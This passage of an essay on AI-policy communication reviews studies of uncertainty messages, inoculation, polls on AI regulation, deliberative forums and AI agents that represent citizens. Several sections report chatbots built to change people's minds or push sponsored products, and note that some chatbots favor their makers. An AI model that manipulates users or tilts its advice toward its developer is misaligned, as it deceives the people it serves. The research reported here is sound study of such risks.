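Only the vague statement lowered trust by a statistically significant amount. Across the four online experiments, a range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 SD and had no clear effect on trust in the source. A vague statement reduced trust in the figure by 0.55 SD and trust in the source by 0.21 SD. Among 1,531 BBC readers, adding a range to the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust in either the figure or the source.

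In an online experiment, describing a figure as "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but it also didn't make readers think the figure was less certain. Adding the word to a shaky number therefore does little to help campaigners tell readers about the uncertainty.

Forecasts are closer to the debate about AI. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), some Britons saw a forecast of about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day in the coming week, and others saw the same forecast with a range of 371 to 1,081. The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source. But in the paper's experiments, admitting uncertainty never increased trust, so communicators shouldn't expect it to.

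Uncertainty about AI risk is harder to communicate than uncertainty in a forecast of next week's deaths. Nobody can calculate a margin of error for the risk of human extinction, and an honest range would mostly show how much experts disagree. People may react worse to expert disagreement than to a statistical range.

Admitting that evidence is weak also makes a message less persuasive. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, people read about eye protection against COVID-19. Those told that the evidence was low quality trusted it less, and were less inclined to wear eye protection, than those told it was high quality. Weak evidence ought to change people's minds less than strong evidence does, even though a campaigner would count that as a loss.

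### Two-sided messages for people with mixed feelings

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues tested all five rules together in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022). They rewrote persuasive official texts about COVID-19 vaccines and a new nuclear power plant to include benefits, harms, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence.

Readers trusted the balanced and persuasive vaccine texts about equally. Among 1,034 people who read about nuclear power, average trust in the information was 4.92 out of 7 for the balanced text and 4.70 for the persuasive one. On both subjects, people who started out skeptical trusted the balanced text more. Only the strongest supporters of vaccines, about 14% of the sample, trusted the persuasive vaccine text slightly more.

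But readers of the persuasive text about nuclear power supported the plant more than readers of the balanced text did, even though they trusted their text less. Kerr and colleagues hadn't asked about support beforehand, so the persuasive text may have raised support or the balanced text may have lowered it. Either way, campaigners who only wanted votes for the plant would have chosen the persuasive text.

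These experiments didn't measure ambivalence, but there is good reason to expect ambivalent people to prefer a two-sided message. Blastland and colleagues warn that people question a communicator's motives when something they care about seems to be missing. Any one-sided message will leave out something that matters to the radiologist with mixed feelings about AI. A two-sided message may leave her just as torn, or draw her toward a compromise, as Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement seems to have done with some readers, but neither outcome is a failure if the evidence is mixed.

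Trust is a poor test of honesty, because a campaign can leave out information and still be trusted. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 763 people chose which of four vaccine messages they found most trustworthy. About 28% chose a message that gave both benefits and harms as absolute risks, and 29% chose one that gave only the benefit, as a relative risk. A treatment that cuts a risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 halves it in relative terms, but helps only one person in 1,000. Many people evidently didn't notice or mind that the second message left out the harms.

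### Inoculation and its misuse

Inoculation goes further than a two-sided message. As *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains, the psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. People first see a weakened version of an argument, which prepares them to resist the full version later. A 2010 meta-analysis found that this works in many settings, and that the resistance extends to arguments the inoculation didn't mention.

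That breadth is also a danger, because inoculation can make people resist good arguments. An advocacy group could prepare people to dismiss anything a company says about safety, and a company could prepare them to dismiss every warning as science fiction. Whichever group reached the public first would make it harder for people to learn.

McGuire's method also depends on people having a view worth protecting. People with mixed feelings about AI hold two views, and a campaign that inoculates only one of them favors that side. It is fairer to teach people to recognize misleading tactics that anyone might use. In one field experiment, researchers reached about 5.4 million YouTube users with 90-second video advertisements about emotional language, false choices and scapegoating. A video about AI could explain why choosing between banning it and leaving it unregulated is a false choice.

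### Warning people about chatbots

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand warned some people that chatbots can sound confident and still be wrong, can be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue. Everyone then talked with a chatbot that tried to change their mind. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

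The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. But people who weren't warned moved by about 8 points on average on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced the change by about 2 points, which would be about a quarter. The two estimates probably differ because they weight the topics differently. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference.

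Telling people only that they are talking to an AI does much less. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to do this for chatbots. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk with a persuasive chatbot. The chatbot moved people 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label, because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including its goal, it moved them only 6.3 points.

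Disclosure doesn't always protect people well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), more than half of shoppers chose a sponsored product even after learning that the chatbot would promote some products. Only 22% chose one when using ordinary search results, about the share expected by chance.

A warning could also make people ignore chatbots that are right. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in general trust in AI, but someone can trust AI as much as before and still dismiss a correct answer. They didn't test whether people learned less from an accurate, balanced chatbot.

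Teaching people about AI may make them resist its persuasion indiscriminately. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 274 participants a 15-minute tutorial in which they played an AI model in training. The tutorial lowered the odds that a chatbot would persuade them by 42%. If half would otherwise have agreed, about 37% would agree after the tutorial. The chatbots succeeded less often whether they were asking for a charity donation, recommending a hotel or soliciting money for no good reason. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build general resistance, although people did rate the hotel chatbot as more truthful after it.

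The table shows why this matters. The numbers are invented, and give how far a chatbot moves people toward its conclusion:

| | Accurate chatbot | Misleading chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10 points | 10 points |
| Warning that makes people doubt everything | 5 points | 5 points |
| Warning that helps people tell the difference | 9 points | 3 points |

Suppose nine conversations in ten are with an accurate chatbot, and a warning makes people doubt everything, reducing persuasion by 5 points per conversation. Over ten conversations, it prevents 5 points of misleading persuasion and 45 points of accurate persuasion. To find out whether a warning has this effect, researchers need to randomize both the warning and the chatbot's accuracy. Until someone does that, warnings look promising as protection against manipulation, but nobody knows how much accurate persuasion they also prevent.

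### Three tests of honesty

A campaigner who wants to be honest could ask three questions before publishing a message about AI.

**Would the message hold up if people knew who sponsored it and how it was selected?** The test is to imagine the message with a line added, such as "An AI company paid for this" or "We tested 18 messages and chose the one people found most compelling". A message fails if the sponsor needs the audience not to know this. The warnings about Chinese AI from influencers who didn't make clear who was paying them would fail. A message can pass even if disclosure makes it less persuasive, because people sometimes discount true claims from a sponsor they dislike.

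A message about AI risk should describe expert disagreement fairly by giving a rough idea of how many experts hold each view, or by saying that nobody knows. Quoting one famous scientist is not enough, and neither is saying "experts disagree" when nearly all of them agree.

**Does the message leave out anything that would change the listener's mind?** A campaigner can check by asking what a well-informed opponent would add first. If hearing it would lead many listeners to change their minds, it belongs in the message.

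The dial-tested script that moves from job losses to catastrophe isn't dishonest just because of its order. It would fail the first test if its sponsor cared mainly about catastrophe and hid this, and the third if it led people to think that job losses are evidence of catastrophe.

### Two claims rewritten

Campaigns could easily misuse two numbers mentioned in comments on *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton raised his estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe from 10% to 10–20%. In a separate study, AI raised productivity by 40% among a group of consultants. A commenter imagines a boss who hears about the study and raises all of an employee's targets by 40%.

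An advocacy group might write: "The scientists who built AI say it will wipe us out." A version that passes the tests could read:

> Some leading AI researchers think AI could cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize, puts the chance of disaster at 10–20%. Other experts think it is far lower. These estimates are personal judgments, because there is no past record to calculate from. Some researchers who take the danger seriously think today's AI systems couldn't cause extinction, but worry that more capable ones could. We campaign for stricter AI rules, which could also delay some of AI's benefits.

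An industry group might write: "AI makes workers 40% more productive. Don't let regulation take that away." The same standard would give:

> In one study, AI made a group of consultants 40% more productive. Other workers may gain less or nothing. Higher productivity can lead to higher pay, higher targets or fewer jobs, and one study of consultants can't show which will happen. Some AI rules would delay these gains, and others would hardly affect them. AI companies fund us and would profit from lighter rules.

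Both versions still depend on a number that somebody chose. A survey of many experts would be better than Hinton's estimate alone, and several studies of different jobs would be better than one. The industry group should also say what the study counted as productivity, since finishing more work is different from doing it better.

The rewritten claims are several times longer than the originals, and many people won't read them. For a poster, the advocacy group could write "Some leading AI researchers fear human extinction. Others think that's very unlikely." The industry group could write "AI made some consultants 40% more productive. Your job may be different." The sponsor's name would go underneath.

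## Whether policy may rest on opinion that can be moved

Legislators on both sides of the AI debate cite polls, but advertisements, chatbots and question wording can all shift the opinions that polls record. How much this should concern legislators depends on what public opinion is for, and political theorists disagree about that.

### Four views of what public opinion is for

Robert Dahl wrote in 1971 that a democratic government keeps responding to the preferences of its citizens, whom it treats as political equals. On this view, it doesn't matter where an opinion came from. Election officials don't ask voters how they made up their minds, and someone who fears AI because of a film has the same say as someone who builds it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) adds the practical point that people are more likely to trust and obey AI rules that match what they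 want.

Suppose an AI company advertises for a year, a majority comes to favor light rules, and the company's lobbyists cite that majority in Congress. A government that responds to the majority is in effect responding to the company.

The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels think mass opinion is too thin to guide policy. In 1975 Achen blamed unstable survey answers on vague questions, but in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) he and Bartels take a less flattering view of voters. They argue that most people pay little attention to politics, pick the party that suits their social identity and get many of their policy opinions from it. They also argue that voters punish governments for droughts and, in a disputed example, for shark attacks. On this account, elections can still remove leaders but give little guidance on AI policy.

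Campaigns can move public opinion, but lobbyists can persuade officials and experts too. If legislators ignored the public, AI companies would need to win over only a few hundred people. The argument about beating China already seems to have worked better on officials than on voters. And people who couldn't write an AI law may still know what they want it to protect.

James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, thinks the opinion that should count is what people conclude after balanced briefing and discussion. His view answers Achen and Bartels by treating inattention as something a good process can correct. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that moderated discussion among people who disagree seems to reduce polarization even on bitterly contested issues. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin asks whether technology could spread such discussions widely enough to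 change how people vote.

However, the participants may disagree with the public they were supposed to represent. It isn't clear why millions of people who never heard the briefing should accept the conclusions of a few hundred who did. The organizers also choose the questions and the experts.

Lisa Disch argued in a 2011 article that politicians and campaigners always help to form the preferences they claim to represent. Many Americans probably had no view on data centers until a neighbor or a candidate told them what one might do to their electricity bill. If Disch is right, no public opinion is free of influence, and the important question is whether people can challenge those who claim to speak for them.

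However, a debate can be open to everyone and still be lopsided. Critics of a $50 million advertising campaign are free to reply, but few people may hear them. Disch's standard doesn't specify how much opposition is enough. Her view still fits the evidence on AI best, since news, advertising and chatbots have influenced nearly everyone pollsters could survey, but legislators need a more definite way to apply it.

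### The symmetry argument

If Congress should ignore polls that favor AI regulation because a good campaign could change the answers, it should ignore claims that the public supports rapid development for the same reason. For example, it would have to disregard the conclusion of RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* that Americans broadly share the White House's view that the country is in a race for AI dominance. The popularity of chatbots doesn't show consent to rapid development either, because people can use a product without approving of how fast companies develop it.

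Legislators also have no neutral option if they ignore public opinion. If Congress passes no AI law, companies will keep building AI under the existing rules on liability, copyright and electricity, and some people will gain while others lose. Keeping those rules is a policy choice that needs justification as much as a new law does.

Defenders of light regulation can reply that those who want restrictions must justify them, so doubts about public opinion should count against new rules. That may be right, but the argument rests on liberty and would hold regardless of poll results. It is also weaker when a company's choices put other people at risk. Some advocates argue instead that doubts should favor caution because a catastrophe can't be undone. But caution can also cause irreversible harm if it delays a cure and patients die waiting for it.

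The symmetry argument also applies to safety advocates, who can't dismiss enthusiasm for AI as a product of advertising and then treat fear of AI as what the public really thinks. But it doesn't follow that all opinions are equally easy to move. A 40-point lead in many polls is better evidence than a 5-point lead in one, so legislators have to examine particular findings.

### How polls become campaign tools

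Some organizations publish polls to influence the debate they measure. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, from January 2026, reported that voters in battleground Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, by 55% to 19%. Alongside the figures, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that voters were sending a clear message and that "we need AI legislation now". But voters can be worried about AI without supporting a particular bill.

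Several surveys in 2026 asked in different ways about AI safety and competition with China. In April, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between the two. Swartz, who works for the firm, reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority wanted stricter rules even if that might mean ceding the lead in AI to China. Swartz mentions no outside client for the poll.

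The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors, musicians and writers whose jobs AI threatens, commissioned another survey. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the belief that it is important for America to lead China in technology. Comparing the popularity of two ideas doesn't show which one people would give up, though the headline makes it sound as if they had chosen between them. The coalition also called its cause "a vote-moving issue", but popularity alone doesn't show that an issue changes how people vote.

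RAND and Pew Research Center both asked about American leadership in AI without mentioning any trade-offs. RAND asked people to rate the importance of US dominance in AI from 0 to 10. In Pew's June survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important.

Change Research found in March 2025 that most voters wanted to maintain America's lead in AI and also wanted stricter rules, even if those rules made American companies less competitive. A sponsor can therefore show support for the AI race by asking only about leadership, or support for safety by asking about the trade-off.

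One weakness of the trade-off question is that many voters who would accept "ceding the lead" may not think the United States has one. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked who was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States, 36% said China, 18% said they were equal and 33% weren't sure. The question is also vague about what ceding the lead would cost, and voters might answer differently if asked about China gaining a military advantage.

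America's New Majority Project, which divides voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", was unusually open about the purpose of its polling. In an earlier survey, it found that Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development over policies that allow it, by 66% to 19%. Under the heading "How to use this data", it advised readers that the threat of China taking the lead "can soften support for restrictions".

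### Four checks on a reported preference

Before relying on a poll, a legislator could ask four questions about the preference it reports:

1. **Rewording.** Does the preference survive a fair change in the question, including a change in the alternatives?
2. **Counterargument.** Does it survive after people hear the best case against it?
3. **Time.** Do the same people still hold it months later?
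4. **Disclosure.** Does it survive when people know who paid for the poll and for any messages they have seen?

A preference that fails isn't worthless, but it is weak evidence of what the public wants.

#### General support for regulation

For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing, with 23% opposed, to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation.

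The institute wrote all eight versions, and some of the answer options were uneven. The option of mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the option of no regulation left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. A fairer method is to let an opponent help write the questions. For a poll on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, the institute drafted the wording with Dean Ball, a skeptic of AI regulation. According to the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, supporters still outnumbered opponents by two and a half to one.

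The June survey also shows how much a result can depend on the alternatives:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Local data centers with AI guardrails or none at all | 47% | 38% |
| No local data centers or ones without AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
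| Local data centers with AI guardrails or without AI-specific rules | 73% | 6% |

A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters chose a ban on more powerful AI, or that only 21% did. Yet the voters as a group were consistent, preferring standards to both a ban and no regulation, and a ban to no regulation. This ranking is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented 1,202 adults with a proposal to test AI programs before companies or agencies use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan. Participants read five arguments for the proposal and five against. Between 77% and 84% found each argument for it convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against it convincing. In the first pair, 83% found the argument for testing convincing and 60% the argument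 against, so at least 43% found both convincing. In the end, 79% favored the proposal, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats.

The respondents had mixed reasons but still reached a clear decision. The survey was imperfect, because a favorable argument always came first and some favorable arguments described real people harmed by AI, while the opposing ones were more abstract. It also didn't record opinions beforehand, so nobody knows how many people changed their minds.

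The evidence on change over time is weaker. Change Research found majorities for stricter rules in both 2025 and 2026, but it reported only totals. On disclosure, no pollster appears to have told a random half of respondents who was paying and then compared the two halves' answers. But sponsors with different interests have found support for limits on AI, including one that was looking for ways to soften that support.

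A large majority is also harder to overturn. To erase a lead of 59% to 23%, a campaign would have to switch 18 people in every 100 from support to opposition. Neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment changed anywhere near that many answers. General support for regulating AI is therefore firm enough for legislators to take seriously, but they can't infer from it which rules to write.

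#### Particular designs for regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg tested more specific preferences with a conjoint experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In December 2025, 14,239 people compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal had three features:

- Its purpose was either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation.
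- Either governments or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply either nationally or internationally.

A computer chose each proposal's features at random, so someone might have to choose between a national, safety-focused proposal from technology firms and an international, innovation-focused one from governments. Because the two proposals differ in several ways, a single choice doesn't show which difference mattered. But each person judged nine pairs, and over 128,151 pairs the other features balance out. If safety-focused proposals win more often, the focus on safety must be the reason.

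Proposals focused on safety won about 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those focused on innovation. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time. That is a clear preference, but much smaller than the 78% in the AI Policy Institute's most favorable question.

The other preferences were weaker. Proposals from governments beat those from firms by about 3 points on average, and international proposals beat national ones by about the same. When the proposals differed on one of these features, the more popular option won only about 53% of the time.

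Some of these small preferences also varied with the order of the questions. The advantage for government was 3 to 4 points larger in the second and third sets of questions than in the first, where it must have been close to zero. Some people may have formed this preference while answering the survey. The advantage for international rules was also larger in the third set, but the preference for safety didn't clearly change.

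The proposal listed first in a pair won 55.8% of the time, an advantage almost as large as that from focusing on safety. This doesn't bias the main results, because the computer put each feature first equally often, but it suggests that many people had no strong view about the pair they saw.

Safety was ahead in all seven countries, though in China the lead could have been due to chance. Countries differed on who should make the rules. Brazilians slightly preferred rules from technology firms, the Chinese preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. The experiment gives little support to the claim that Americans want a global AI regulator, although 55% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey supported coordinating standards with allies.

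Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation, industry leadership and national flexibility, conflicts with public preferences. The evidence supports this conclusion for safety but is weaker for the rest. Participants read about the benefits and risks of AI before choosing, so the preference for safety has passed a mild version of the second check. The researchers surveyed people only once and expect preferences to change as people gain experience with AI.

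#### Local votes on data centers

Opposition to data centers holds up less well when the question is reworded. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the share of voters who would ban them locally fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails. That drop reflects a change in the question rather than persuasion. The guardrails included job protections such as retraining, which a real developer might not offer. The option with guardrails led a ban by 9 points, only slightly more than the lead's margin of error of about 8 points after allowing for the survey's weighting.

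The November ballot measures, nearly all of which went against data centers, were a better test of how opinion holds up against counterargument, because candidates and industry groups had been arguing about data centers for months. Voters in some towns may still have heard only one side, and a name like "Build American AI" didn't tell them who was behind an advertisement. The votes also can't show whether opposition will last.

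But a binding vote is a decision as well as evidence about opinion, and its authority comes from rules that everyone accepted beforehand. A town shouldn't overturn the result because a pollster got a different answer with different wording. It could, however, put a regulated data center on the next ballot, since many people who voted no may never have had that choice.

### What happens when people deliberate about AI

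Deliberative exercises combine the first two checks, because participants hear competing arguments and consider several options. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, working with the Behavioural Insights Team, held a deliberative poll in four countries. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people spent a weekend questioning experts and discussing how chatbots should behave. A control group of 1,108 completed the surveys without joining the discussions.

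In Belgium, a panel of 60 citizens discussed AI over three weekends for the foreign ministry. Missions Publiques (2024), one of the organizers, reports average answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Exercise | Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum, United States | AI has a positive impact | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| Meta forum, Germany | AI has a positive impact | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Meta forum, Spain | AI has a positive impact | 65.8% | 74.6% |
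| Meta forum, Brazil | AI has a positive impact | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Belgian panel | I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Belgian panel | The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Belgian panel | AI threatens employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |

People became more favorable to AI in every case. There are explanations for this other than the one an AI company might give, that fear comes from ignorance. The Belgian panel had no control group. A Microsoft employee sat on its oversight committee, and two others were among the speakers and experts its organizers consulted. Meta helped run its own forum and chose the countries. Its participants also got to know the product. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3%.

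People can also come to view AI more favorably without opposing regulation. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots repeat biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. Participants there also came to see more good in AI, so their views may have been as mixed as before but better informed.

The agenda limited what participants in Meta's forum could conclude. They considered 38 proposals on matters such as whether chatbots should seem human or discuss offensive topics, but weren't asked whether governments should regulate the companies that make chatbots. In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in a similar forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but more open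 to it if users had to approve the final step. A company can use that finding to design a product, but a legislator can't tell from it whether the law should require the approval step.

Other organizers set broader agendas. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll in which 202 Americans discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law. In Switzerland, a research center at the technical university EPFL held a citizens' assembly in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists 20 proposals from the assembly's 40 members, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans. The members also asked for long-term research funding, which could benefit their hosts.

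The Swiss assembly also shows how few people deliberate. The organizers invited 7,000 people at random, 734 answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and available for four days, and 40 took part. The 177 were more educated and less right-wing than the others who answered. The organizers partly corrected for this when they chose the 40, but they couldn't correct for differences they hadn't measured, such as how much someone enjoys arguing about technology.

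### AI agents that speak for citizens

AI might let far more people take part in making policy. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each person an AI representative. The agent interviews the person and then argues for their views in a discussion with other people's agents, while another AI system drafts the policy. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think such agents could contribute to many more decisions than a person has time for.

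One experiment tested three ways of involving 746 Americans in dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. Participants rated their satisfaction at an average of 7.6 out of 10 when they joined a discussion themselves, 6.9 when an AI agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy. The other speakers in the discussion were AI agents, so the experiment didn't compare agents with an ordinary citizens' assembly.

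Critics of deliberation have long complained that confident, high-status people dominate discussions. Agents could remove this source of unfairness, since in the simulations each one spoke once per round under an alias. But across 5,947 simulated discussions, an agent won more of what its person wanted if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated its demands in numbers or spoke later. Agents that ran on Claude also won more, and those that ran on Mistral won less. People with equal rights could therefore have unequal influence because their agents run on different models.

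The agents may also agree too easily. When the researchers let them write policies in ordinary language, the agents in all 1,000 discussions had reached agreement by the earliest point at which a discussion could end. The budget task forced them to disagree. A government that let agents write policies in ordinary language could mistake their tendency to agree for public consensus.

Bias is a more serious objection, since some chatbots already favor their makers. In the experiment with real people, one of Google's models interviewed them, spoke for them and drafted the policy. If that model favored Google's interests, the bias could affect every stage. Using models from rival companies would help, and so would letting people reject what their agent said. The researchers suggest limits on how often agents speak, but haven't tested them. In their survey, 80% of participants were at least moderately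 worried that people could manipulate such a system.

Another suggestion is that agents could discuss confidential information that companies and governments can't share with the public. This would make the problem worse, because people couldn't check whether their agent had used the information well. It would also fail Disch's test, because people can't challenge a representative whose reasons are secret.

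Agents that stand in for people without interviewing them seem even less promising. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors, using agents built from real participants' survey records. The agents did not match the panel's starting opinions or how they changed.

AI can help people deliberate without speaking for them. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants used an AI system to think through their views before a group discussion. Their opinions moved by 0.73 points on average, compared with 0.76 and 0.79 in the two conditions without it, and in a similar direction, so the system doesn't seem to have steered them. Opinions within the groups that used it did end up closer together, perhaps because people understood each other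 better or because some gave up a minority view.

People may also stay away from discussions that AI runs. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) described tasks such as checking facts and summarizing arguments to 1,850 Germans, and varied whether a human or an AI did them. People were less interested in taking part when AI did the work, and they expected a worse discussion. The effect was stronger among those who saw AI as risky. A consultation about AI risk that relied on AI would therefore tend to deter the people most worried about it.
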